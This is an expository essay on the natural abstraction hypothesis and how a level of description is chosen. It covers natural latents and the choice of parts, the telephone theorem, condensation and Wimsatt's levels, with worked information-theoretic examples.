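# Choosing a level of description when natural abstractions exist at many scales

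## What an abstraction is, and why its level has to be chosen

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail but keeps enough to make some range of predictions. A street map, for example, leaves out a city's potholes, power lines and building fronts, but a visitor can still use it to work out how to walk from Times Square to Central Park. Scientists describe nearly everything they study this way, usually at several levels at once. A pond can be described as a collection of molecules, cells, organisms or populations, or as an ecosystem. Biologists find each of these descriptions useful, and none of them is mistaken.

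John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in a long series of essays. According to the hypothesis, good summaries come from the structure of the world itself, so very different minds living in it would arrive at much the same concepts. But if molecules, organisms and ecosystems are all natural abstractions, the structure of the world may or may not also determine which of them to use in describing the pond. Perhaps that choice has to depend on the goals and limits of whoever is describing it.

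### Microstates, partitions and levels

A microstate is the most detailed state of a system in a given model. For a gas in a box, it is usually the position and velocity of every molecule. The microstate depends on the model, so a physicist who treats molecules as tiny billiard balls leaves out the electrons inside them and does not count that as a loss.

A coarse-graining is a rule for grouping microstates and treating each group as one state. The groups must form a partition, which means every microstate belongs to exactly one group. A thermometer and a pressure gauge give a partition of the gas's microstates, in which all arrangements of molecules that produce the same two readings belong to the same group, however much they differ otherwise.

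A level, or granularity, is how fine or coarse a description is. In *Levels*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) defines one partition as at least as fine as another if each group in the second is made up of whole groups from the first. The finest partition gives every microstate its own group and loses nothing, while the coarsest puts them all in a single group. The physicists Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that the single group allows flawless prediction, because a system in that state now will certainly be in it tomorrow. That prediction is worthless, so accuracy alone cannot make a coarse-graining a good abstraction; it must also retain something worth predicting.

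Two partitions can also be incomparable, meaning that neither is finer than the other. For example, grouping the microstates of the gas by temperature separates some states that grouping them by the number of molecules in the left half of the box puts together, and vice versa. List therefore treats levels as only partially ordered. The usual picture of levels as a ladder, with physics on the bottom rung, fits only some sets of descriptions.

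### One computer, four descriptions

A computer running a program is a convenient example, because people built it and know how its levels fit together. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, introduces the subject with this example.

| Description | What it tracks | What it discards | What it still predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons | Every charge moving through the chip | Nothing, in this model | Everything in principle; in practice nobody could do the calculation |
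| Voltages | One number at each of many points on the chip | The paths of single electrons | How fast and how cleanly each signal changes |
| Logic gates | A 0 or a 1 on each wire | The exact voltages | The output of each gate for any valid input, within a stated delay |
| Program | The values of variables | The circuits that hold and combine those values | What will appear on the screen |

Describing a computer by its voltages instead of its electrons leaves out an enormous amount of detail. Chan and colleagues note that, in most cases, the voltages still predict what the computer will do almost as well as a model of all the electrons would.

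The grouping is easiest to see in the step from voltages to logic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate lecture, begins with a machine that doesn't group voltages. The machine represents a picture as a varying voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and values in between for greys. The signal passes through a chain of blocks that either copy or invert it, and each block adds a tiny error. A slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different grey, so later blocks can't detect the errors, which accumulate until the picture blurs.

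The solution is to ignore small differences in voltage. Designers pick two thresholds and count any voltage below the lower one as 0 and any voltage above the upper one as 1, so 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts are the same state. Between the thresholds lies a "forbidden zone" in which the designer guarantees nothing. (A true partition must include that zone as a third group, "no valid value".) Each gate must also output voltages well inside the limits it accepts as input, so that a little noise on the wire between two gates does not make a valid bit invalid. The designer gives up the exact voltage and gets a guarantee in return. For a device with three inputs, a table of eight rows gives the output for every possible input pattern, and the output arrives within a known time. The same kind of guarantee holds for any number of gates wired together without loops.

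A description of a program can leave out even the logic gates. When a computer executes the line c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Software in the natural world*. They take this independence to be the defining property of software, and look for levels with the same independence in systems that nobody designed. Wentworth gives a physical reason for it in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers that go in and come out.

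The independence is not perfect. A reader of that essay brought up row hammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and flips their bits. Explaining why those values changed requires describing the charges, because nothing in the program's own terms accounts for it.

These four descriptions form a ladder, since merging groups of states in one description gives the next. A map of the chip's temperature is not on the ladder, because the chip can hold the same bits when hot and when cool, and different bits at the same temperature. But temperature is the description an engineer needs to design the fan.

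Having the finest description of a system does not by itself provide useful summaries of it, so even a very powerful observer may still have to choose a level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, while it ran three video games. The simulation covers all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. In one test they removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game, because the transistors serve simple functions, such as addition, that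 the games use differently. Even with complete data at the bottom level, the methods never recovered the registers, adders and instructions that students of electrical engineering learn about, though better methods might do better.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Most ways of throwing information away are bad. A record of the velocities of a thousand randomly chosen molecules, for example, is both bulky and useless. Every agent is much smaller than its environment, and so has reason to look for the few summaries that work. A further claim is that different agents will find the same ones. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon washes out the effects of each hair's movement, so the mouse could not use them, but the effects of the cat's position and direction last. The same would hold for an animal with a different interest in the cat.

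The hypothesis is really several claims, and one can accept some without the others. Chan and colleagues separate them, and three matter here.

The starting claim is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, one observer may track a turning gear's speed of rotation, another its mass, and a third its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. They all draw on the same relatively small set of information and ignore the far larger remainder.

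They add that this stock is roughly discrete. An agent could in principle track a weighted mixture of the gear's speed and its temperature, and varying the weights would produce a continuous family of such mixtures. They claim that agents use speed and temperature but not the mixtures. Chan and colleagues expect some blurring, because agents with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but the hypothesis requires the blurring to be too small for one concept to blend into the next.

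Finally, general-purpose agents can learn any abstraction in the stock. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples. If this holds generally, people should eventually be able to learn a future machine's concepts, and the machine should be able to learn theirs. The exception is that a larger mind may track things in more detail than a human mind can hold.

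Wentworth has also proposed mathematical definitions of a natural abstraction, including the natural latent, and has proved theorems about some of them. Chan and colleagues reviewed the mathematics as of 2023 and found no theorem implying that agents converge on the same abstractions or that abstractions are discrete. They still thought the hypothesis plausible, based on examples and intuition, and wanted experiments to settle it.

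### Being good and being chosen

The question of which abstractions are good is easily confused with the question of which good abstraction an agent should use on a given occasion. The hypothesis is mainly about the first question.

In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth starts from the idea that an abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to some set of questions. He notes that this doesn't separate good abstractions from bad ones, since any summary qualifies if one chooses the questions it happens to answer. He therefore calls an abstraction natural when a large set of questions about a system all need roughly the same information. For example, one can work out the pressure of a gas near equilibrium, and any other bulk measurement, from its temperature, volume and number of molecules. This is due to the physics of the gas, not the physicist's choice of questions.

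This test rules out some properties. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) compares being locked with being biologically fit. Both take very different physical forms. A padlock has little in common with a combination lock, and a fit cockroach has little in common with a fit daffodil. But there is a theory of natural selection, while there is not much of a theory to be had about locked things in general. That difference doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and it is why fitness, unlike being locked, helps to define a level worth having.

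Several abstractions of the same system can pass the test. Bits make it easy to answer many questions about a chip, but many other questions depend on its voltages. Physics has many such cases. Physicists can describe a gas by a few totals for the whole box, by densities that vary from place to place, or by how many molecules have each position and velocity. Shalizi and Moore observe that if the right grouping of microstates were purely a fact about the gas, physicists would have to use one of these levels, but theories at more than one of them have been tested successfully. They think the observer supplies the initial variables and the system's dynamics determine how to refine them. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) makes a similar point about entropy. Physicists may group the microstates differently, but once they fix a grouping, the entropy is an objective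 answer to a question that interests them.

The three sub-claims leave the same gap, which is that two agents can each use a subset of one common stock of concepts and still share none. Either agent could learn the other's concepts, but this only narrows the gap, because an agent may not use a concept it is able to use. For example, a chip designer knows what a variable is but has no use for the idea while checking whether noise will corrupt a signal.

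How good an abstraction is depends partly on goals. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* imagined two friends who want as many DNA strings as possible to turn into prime numbers when put through a standard scrambling function. This property is a useful concept for those two but noise for nearly everyone else. Someone replied in the same discussion that writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a very wide range of goals, while the scrambled version serves very few. That seems right, and it makes naturalness a matter of how many purposes an abstraction serves, though an agent can't learn from that number which purpose it has.

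None of this proves that the choice of level is open. Some further standard might rank the same good level highest for every purpose. Even without such a standard, the world might determine a common list of candidate levels, and goals would determine only which one to use. That would preserve much of what Wentworth wants. But a good level at one scale does not by itself rule out a good level at another, so an argument that the world determines a single level would need a further premise.

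### Asking a machine for a human concept

The gap matters to anyone who wants a machine to act on a concept that people have. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth remarks that people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Someone trying to teach a machine what people value could therefore search only among the natural abstractions and ignore nearly all the goals definable over the world's microstate. He adds that babies must already have some such advantage, since they can learn what an apple is from one or two examples. So many rules could sort pictures into apples and non-apples that finding the right one by elimination would take an impossible number of examples.

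If the hypothesis is true, this greatly reduces the number of candidates, but several may remain. Suppose a forestry service tells an automated system to protect a forest. "Forest" might mean these trees, the populations of the species that live there, or the ecosystem as a whole. All three are good abstractions, and in most of the examples the service could supply, all three do well or badly together. But suppose that in a dry year, felling a third of the trees would save the rest from fire. A system that had learned to protect each tree would leave them all standing, while one that had learned to protect the ecosystem would start cutting. Pointing means getting a system to take one specific concept, and not a similar one, as the object of its task. Here the similar concepts are also good abstractions, so a test that only rules out bad ones would accept all three.

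## Natural latents and the choice of parts

Deciding whether the trees, the species or the ecosystem is the natural abstraction of a forest requires an exact definition of a natural abstraction. Wentworth's most developed definition is the natural latent, which he worked out with David Lorell. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable for someone who can see only the molecules. A natural latent contains the information that different parts of a system share, and nothing else.

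The mathematics of natural latents applies only after someone has divided the system into parts. Each division has at most one natural latent, apart from differences in how people express it. A different division of the same system can have a natural latent at a different level.

### The two conditions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions that a variable must meet to be a natural latent over a chosen set of parts.

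The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of one another for anyone who knows the variable. For example, earlier rolls of a die that may be loaded help predict the next roll only for someone who doesn't know the die's bias, so the bias mediates between the rolls.

The second condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the variable. If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant because every patch shows it.

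Either condition is easy to meet alone. The full microstate always mediates, since knowing it leaves nothing to learn from any part. A constant is always redundant. A variable that meets both conditions must contain everything the parts share and only what each part reveals on its own. The temperature of a gas near equilibrium meets both when the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Any chunk of reasonable size reveals the temperature, and collisions have erased whatever else one chunk might have revealed about another.

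Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy of S given X, written H(S | X), is the average uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. It is zero if X determines S, and one bit if S is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the entropy of the latent given whichever single part leaves it most uncertain. With two parts, the mediation error is the information they still carry about each other once the latent is known.

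### Why two agents would agree

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable over the same parts. Suppose two parts, X₁ and X₂, have a mediator M and a redundant variable S. M contains all the information the two parts share. Each part reveals S, so S is part of that shared information, and M therefore determines S.

In the approximate case, H(S | M) is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* has a short proof of this that uses only the standard rules of entropy. A version of the argument follows, where I(A; B | M) is the information that A and B carry about each other for someone who already knows M.

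1. The uncertainty about S given M has two components, the uncertainty that X₁ would remove and the uncertainty that it would leave: H(S | M) = I(S; X₁ | M) + H(S | M, X₁). The second component is no larger than the redundancy error, because X₁ alone nearly settles S.
2. Adding X₂ to S can only increase what the pair reveals about X₁, so I(S; X₁ | M) is at most I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(S; X₁ | M, X₂). The first of these terms is the mediation error. The second is no larger than the redundancy error, because X₂ alone also nearly settles S.
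3. Adding these limits gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all biases, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

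A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. They hold the same information, just as a temperature in Celsius holds the same information as that temperature in Fahrenheit.

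Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between those parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, however strange Bob's concepts are. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first part as his latent, since it trivially accounts for all the dependence, so the guarantee requires that Alice's latent be recoverable from the first part alone. The same argument applies to the second part, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

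This theorem partly fills a gap that Chan and colleagues found in 2023, when no theorem implied that agents would converge. But it only shows when translation is possible, not which concepts agents will learn. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with limited memory to favour the smallest mediator, and agents that can't rely on any single observation to favour the largest redundant variable, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof. Translation could also be impractical. Chan and colleagues point out that some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the scrambled version keeps all the information in a form nobody can use.

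The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on where one part ends and the next begins, an assumption Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. But Alice and Bob can describe each part differently. Alice could record a chunk of gas in different units or coordinates from Bob, and the natural latent would be the same.

In a small test, Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, ran a standard clustering program twice on a well-known data set of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower. The two runs began from different starting points and stood in for two agents. The parts were the four measurements, and the candidate latent was each flower's cluster. The theory limited the uncertainty about one run's label, given the other's, to 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other. These limits ignore a mismatch between the two runs' predictions,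 which the theory couldn't yet handle. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, out of about 1.57 bits in each label. The two runs largely agreed on the clusters, but both had received the same four measurements, so the test couldn't show whether two agents would agree on the measurements too.

### One system, several divisions

Some ways of dividing a system into parts have no natural latent. Suppose the parts are three single flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but it can't be determined from any one of them. A single flip gives at most its own result, which can't be determined from the other flips. If the parts are instead two batches of 500 flips, the bias is a natural latent to a good approximation, because either batch gives a decent estimate of it.

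The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, shows the same dependence on the size and spacing of the parts. It consists of a large grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. If each magnet is a part, there is no useful natural latent, because neighbours affect each other directly. If the parts are large patches that are far apart, the natural latent depends on how strong the tendency to align is. When it is strong, most of the grid points the same way, and that direction is the natural latent. When it is weak, distant patches are independent, and the natural latent is empty.

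In other cases, two ways of dividing a system into parts both work but have different natural latents. For example, two cylinders of gas at different temperatures might have pistons of the same size pushing against each other. Near equilibrium, separated chunks of gas within the first cylinder share a pressure and a temperature, so the natural latent over those chunks contains both. The two cylinders share only the pressure, so the natural latent over the cylinders is the pressure alone. Whether the first cylinder's temperature is part of the natural latent or a local detail therefore depends on how we divide the same gas.

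The natural latent of a teacup also depends on the choice of parts, according to an argument that Wentworth and Lorell sketch but don't prove. If the parts are the states of the cup at widely separated times, the natural latent is the cup's shape, because the shape stays the same while the cup moves about. If the parts are the paths of the cup's particles, the natural latent is the path of the whole cup, because someone who knows the shape can work out that path from the path of any one particle.

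If the parts are features of one dog, such as its genome, face and bark, then the fact that it is a dog is roughly a natural latent, because each feature reveals that fact. The general properties of dogs, such as having four legs, are natural latents only if the parts are large random sets of dogs, because a single dog may have three legs.

The parts can determine how finely to divide a single quantity. A reader gave an example in the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025; ∃ means "there exists"). Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person's goose pimples disappear at about the same temperature. The mirror and the skin each show only whether the room is above or below that point, so the natural latent over the two is temperature coarse-grained into two groups. If the parts were two thermometers, it would be the temperature to within a degree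 or so.

The post concerns stochastic natural latents, a looser kind whose value the parts need not fully determine. The temperature in this example is one. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one that the parts do determine, with an error of comparable size. Their first proof contained a mistake they couldn't fix, and a new proof followed a year later.

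### Two levels in one data set

We can calculate how the choice of parts affects the level in a small artificial example. Let R be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 200 groups, and each has its own bit, G, which matches R with probability 80%. Each group has 100 members, and each member's bit matches its group's G with probability 90%. An observer sees only the members' 20,000 bits.

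Suppose the parts are two halves of one group, with 50 members in each half. The natural latent is that group's G. The members depart from G independently, so mediation is exact, and a majority vote in either half gives the wrong G less than once in a trillion times. R fails both conditions. One group indicates R correctly only 80% of the time, and someone who knows R can still learn about one half from the other, because both depend on G.

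If the parts are two halves of the collection, with 100 groups in each, the natural latent is R. Each group's G departs from R independently, and a vote among the groups in either half gives the wrong R less than once in ten billion times. No single group's G is a natural latent here, because we can predict it from the other half only 80% of the time.

Two single groups have no informative natural latent. R mediates between them, but observing only one group leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about R. The first group's G also mediates, but it matches the second group's G only 68% of the time (both match R 64% of the time, and both differ from R 4% of the time). An empty summary comes fairly close to meeting the conditions, since the two groups share only about 0.1 bits of information, but it doesn't help predict anything.

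G and R are therefore both natural latents of the same data, at different levels. They also differ in what they predict well:

| What the observer knows | A new member of the same group | A member of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| One group's G | 90% correct | about 64% correct |
| R | 74% correct | 74% correct |

G is better for predicting another member of a familiar group, and R is better for predicting a member of a new group. Random guessing is right half the time in both cases. The two conditions don't rank either above the other, because they apply only after someone has chosen the parts.

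Treating each of the 20,000 members as a separate part would avoid choosing groups, but redundancy would fail because one member is too unreliable to reveal either G or R. Earlier versions of the theory required only that the latent be recoverable after leaving out any one part. The 200 group bits together meet this weaker condition, and a vote among them reveals R. This natural latent therefore contains both levels, and nothing in the definition separates them. Chan and colleagues had a similar complaint about the mathematics of 2023, which defined all the redundant information at once and did not deal with the separate concepts inside it.

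### Where the parts come from

Chan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that all the proposed definitions depend on how one splits a system into variables. Some ways to exploit this are trivial. Adding a copy of a variable makes its contents redundant, and merging two variables into one removes any redundancy between them.

Chan and colleagues' more interesting example involves two particles on a line that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the parts are the two positions, they share a piece of information, which side the particles are on, and either position reveals it. But the centre of mass and the distance between the particles describe the same system just as completely. In the simplest version, each particle strays a little, at random, from a common point on one side or the other. The centre of mass then shows which side they are on, the distance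 shows only how far apart they are, and the two share no information. Physicists often use both descriptions, and Chan and colleagues see no clear reason to call one of them right.

Wentworth responds that the universe has a strongly preferred division into parts. Causes act locally, so agents will agree on what is near what in space and time, and they can use the states of the world at particular places and times as the parts. Nobody would naturally use variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of space. Wentworth and Lorell want to base their arguments for agreement between agents on this shared notion of locality at the lowest level.

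This excludes many perverse divisions, but perhaps also some sensible ones. For example, the centre of mass of a large cloud of particles is not local, yet physicists use it all the time.

Locality does much less to settle the level. In the worked example, the members of each group could be side by side, with the groups spread across a landscape. Splitting one group in half and splitting the landscape in half would then both produce perfectly local parts, but the first split would give G and the second R. Likewise, chunks of gas within one cylinder are no more local than the two cylinders are. Agents who share a notion of nearness still have to decide how large and how far apart the parts should be. If they decide differently, they can find different natural latents without being mistaken.

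A similar choice comes up further from the physics. When there are many teacups, Wentworth and Lorell want the word "teacup" to refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and they treat the features of those shapes as the parts. They don't specify these features, which they say is probably the biggest gap in their model. A short list of coarse features might separate cups from bowls, while a longer list might separate teacups from coffee cups.

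### When no single part reveals the concept

Another difficulty is that many good concepts can't be detected in any of the smallest parts alone. An atom in a dog could equally well be in a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is not redundant over atoms. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) sets out a plan for building abstractions on top of one another, starting from synergistic information, which several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. The simplest example is whether two random bits differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the answer, but knowing both determines it. In a larger example, eight adjacent cells are lit in a 100 by 100 grid. Their shape is obvious from the whole grid, but almost nothing about it can be learned from any one cell.

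A dog doesn't fit this pattern exactly either. Identifying it doesn't take all of its atoms, since the head or one strand of DNA would do. There is also no fixed number of atoms that is enough. A small connected region that includes some DNA could identify the dog, but the same number of atoms scattered through its body would reveal very little.

Ruthenis proposes treating the dog as a natural latent over intermediate features, such as a strand of DNA, the shape of a skull and the sound of a bark. Each of these is a joint property of many smaller pieces, and each reveals that the animal is a dog. This works only for someone who already knows that the object is an ordinary animal. Otherwise, what looks like a dog's head might belong to a statue. So a concept can become redundant over a set of features only after a broader concept has narrowed the possibilities.

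The general procedure starts from a set of low-level variables. For every subset, it computes the information that the members carry only jointly and adds the result to the set as a new variable. Then, for every subset of the enlarged set, it extracts the information that all the members share and removes whatever a larger subset also shares. It discards any variables left empty. The remaining variables form a partial order, with widely shared information at the top and details at the bottom.

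The resulting hierarchy has more layers in some places than in others. Ruthenis notes that Earth has more layers than Mars because it has cells, organisms, populations and societies, so no single setting of coarseness could pick out the same level everywhere. The hierarchy can also branch, as when one person belongs to both a company and a political movement, and their behaviour is part of two larger systems that may hardly affect each other. List's partial ordering of levels describes this branching better than a single sequence does.

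The procedure still counts some information twice. For example, two random bits and a third bit recording whether they differ take three bits to write down but contain only two bits of information. The procedure would be far too slow if taken literally, because 100 variables have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Ruthenis does not yet have exact definitions of shared and joint information. The procedure also does not supply the lowest-level variables it starts from, and Ruthenis describes the need for a suitable set as a deceptively major problem.

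One reader suggested requiring only that "dog" be recoverable from each subset of atoms large and informative enough to identify a dog. This is simpler, but it depends on which subsets are chosen, and choosing them seems to require knowing what a dog is. A reader of the 2025 post made a related proposal that partly avoids this problem. It would look for natural latents over many collections of variables, prefer those recoverable from small subsets, and add each one found to the list of variables, so that later latents could build on earlier ones.

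Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a more developed way to describe a system at several levels at once. It allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations, not just one for the whole system, although most of these latents are usually empty. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. A good model has a variable for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre, and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

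To score such a model, one takes each subset of the observations, adds up the information in all the latents that bear on it, and compares the total with the information in the observations themselves. The smaller the excess, the better the score. If two agents have perfect scores on the same observations, their concepts match at every level, provided that each latent is counted together with all those above it. The uniqueness of a natural latent is the special case with only one shared latent at the top.

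Condensation would represent the worked example with R at the top, the 200 group bits below it, and the members' individual departures at the bottom. If each observation is half of one group, the excess for a single observation is about 0.72 bits, because one group gives so little information about R. R is therefore a poor concept for an observer who will only ever see one group. The excess almost disappears for observations from 100 groups, so R is a very good concept for an observer who sees many.

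Agents who used condensation would no longer have to choose between G and R in advance. But *Condensation and relevance* notes that the theory, like that of natural latents, assumes that the agents already share some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments. An agent whose instruments recorded only one member from each group could still work out R from 200 readings. It could not, however, tell how much of a reading's departure from R was due to the group and how much to the member, so G would not appear among its concepts.

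## Whether levels are separate or shade into one another

An agent can divide a gas into parts of any size, from a cubic millimetre to a cubic kilometre. As the parts grow, the natural latent over them might change gradually, in which case there would be as many levels as sizes. Or it might stay the same over a wide range of sizes and then change quickly, which would leave a few separate levels.

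Whether levels are separate matters to anyone who has to specify one to somebody else. Suppose the forestry service gives its system examples of what to protect, and the system can infer from them only that the thing is about ten kilometres across, to within a factor of ten either way. If the only good candidates are a tree ten metres across and an ecosystem ten kilometres across, the examples are enough to identify the ecosystem. If there is a good abstraction at every size, the examples fit any stretch of woodland between one and a hundred kilometres across. More examples would narrow that range but never reduce it to a single candidate.

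### The claim that natural abstractions are discrete

Wentworth holds that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another, so anyone who indicates one closely enough has indicated it exactly. His evidence is again that people learn words from a few examples, which would be impossible if a word such as "snow" could have any of a vast number of slightly different meanings. Two people may define snow slightly differently, but Wentworth doesn't think the brain stores word meanings as definitions. His claim also allows finer concepts, such as several kinds of snow, provided that each kind is clearly distinct from the others.

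The mathematics of natural latents doesn't exclude mixtures of the turning gear's speed and temperature, for example, even though only the speed and temperature themselves are supposed to be natural abstractions. Any patch of the gear is enough to work out both quantities, and so any mixture of them. Someone who knows only their product and ratio can also recover the speed and temperature. The natural latent over patches of the gear is therefore the two quantities together, with no preferred way of separating them.

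Other parts can separate speed from temperature, as the two cylinders of gas separated pressure from temperature. If a long chain connects the gear to another in a colder room, the natural latent over the two gears is speed alone. Speed and temperature are distinct here because they travel by different routes.

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks abstractions don't have to be discrete and could quite possibly form a continuum. He is mainly concerned with human values. People describe one another in many vocabularies, and several of the concepts they use could be called "human values". Steiner thinks that if any of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are. The structure of the world would still rule out most candidates, but the greater the number of similar ones left, the more carefully someone would have to choose examples to tell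 them apart.

Steiner doesn't show that any particular family of concepts is continuous, but Wentworth's evidence from word learning isn't decisive either. If a listener's concept of snow differed slightly from the speaker's, the difference would hardly ever matter, so their conversations would go just as well as if their concepts were identical.

### The telephone theorem

The telephone theorem is the closest Wentworth has come to deriving discrete levels from mathematics. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. One whisper may leave a listener unsure whether the word was "dish" or "fish". By the end of a long line, almost the only information left is what nearly every player passed on nearly perfectly, which might be only the length of the message.

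In the theorem, layers of the physical world take the place of the players. For example, someone who measures a toaster's temperature from across the room relies on many successive layers of air. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on the states of the layers, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The argument has three steps:

1. No layer can contain information about M₀ that the previous layer lacked, so the information that Mₙ carries about M₀ never increases with n.
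2. This information can't fall below zero. A quantity that never increases and has a lower limit must level off, so far enough along the chain, further layers lose almost nothing.
3. If one layer has lost nothing that the previous layer had, both layers give the same probabilities for M₀. Some function of the one therefore equals some function of the other.

Wentworth calls an equality of this kind a deterministic constraint. In the limit, these constraints carry all the information that survives. For an isolated box of gas, the layers can be its states at successive times. The energy, volume and number of molecules then survive, while chaotic collisions eventually destroy all other information.

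The theorem doesn't prove the claim of discreteness, even though it seems to make information all or nothing. It also holds for a chain that loses no information, and it sets no limit on how many quantities survive. So it doesn't show that the surviving summary is small or that it consists of separate concepts.

The constraints also need not hold exactly at any finite stage. Suppose someone cuts a new piece of string to match an old one, with a random error of typical size σ, then throws the old piece away. After 100 rounds the typical error is 10σ, and it keeps growing without limit. If they instead cut two new pieces to match each old one, there are 2ⁿ pieces after n rounds, and their average length typically differs from the original by σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is always less than σ. The average still changes in every round, but by less and less, so some information about the original length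 survives indefinitely.

### The same gear at different distances

A more basic problem is that very few useful abstractions last until the infinite limit. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear, whose speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. They add that no gear's speed will matter at the heat death of the universe either. They ask whether clearly separable levels exist at finite distances or whether each passes smoothly into the next, which can't be determined from a theorem about the limit.

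A small calculation shows what determines whether levels are separate or shade into one another. Suppose a line of players passes along two bits, A and B. At each step, A has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping and B a 1 in a million chance. A bit that flips with probability e at each step matches its original value after n steps with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ.

| Steps from the source | A still correct | B still correct |
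|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 57% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

Observers within ten steps of the source can use both bits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps away, A is gone and B is almost intact, so all observers in that range would use the same summary. These are two separate levels, and an observer's distance determines which one is useful. Both bits are lost in the infinite limit, so neither level appears there.

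Now suppose there are thousands of bits, with chances of flipping spread evenly across the powers of ten between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. At almost any distance, some of these bits are partly faded. The best summary shrinks a little with every step, so it never stays the same for long. Levels are separate where there are large gaps between the rates at which information fades, and otherwise they shade into one another. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers look for plateaus, which are long stretches where the summary stays the same, instead of taking the limit.

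### Wimsatt's peaks

Philosophers had a picture of this kind decades before the natural abstraction hypothesis. William Wimsatt's *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". His diagrams plot how regularly objects behave against the logarithm of their size, and levels are the peaks on the graph.

The diagrams show several imagined worlds. One has sharp peaks at regular intervals, so its scientists would have little doubt about where the levels were. Another has no sharp peaks, and its scientists might suspect that they had chosen the wrong variables. In a third, the peaks are sharp for atoms but become lower and broader as size increases. Wimsatt believes that the real world resembles the third, at least over the middle range of sizes. At astronomical sizes, objects may again be well defined and interact in only a few ways.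 If he is right, levels are hardest to tell apart at around the scale of everyday human life, where people name most things.

He argues that the peaks are facts about nature, because size affects which forces matter. For example, a dust particle and a bacterium have almost nothing in common except their size and mass, yet both jiggle in water as molecules strike them. Size isn't always enough, since a black hole as small as a bacterium would be far too heavy to jiggle. If levels were only a convention, people could choose a much neater one, such as counting a new level whenever two similar objects join. Doubling describes the first few divisions of a fertilized egg, but after that, cells specialize, divide at different rates and die, and the powers of two no longer correspond to anything in the animal.

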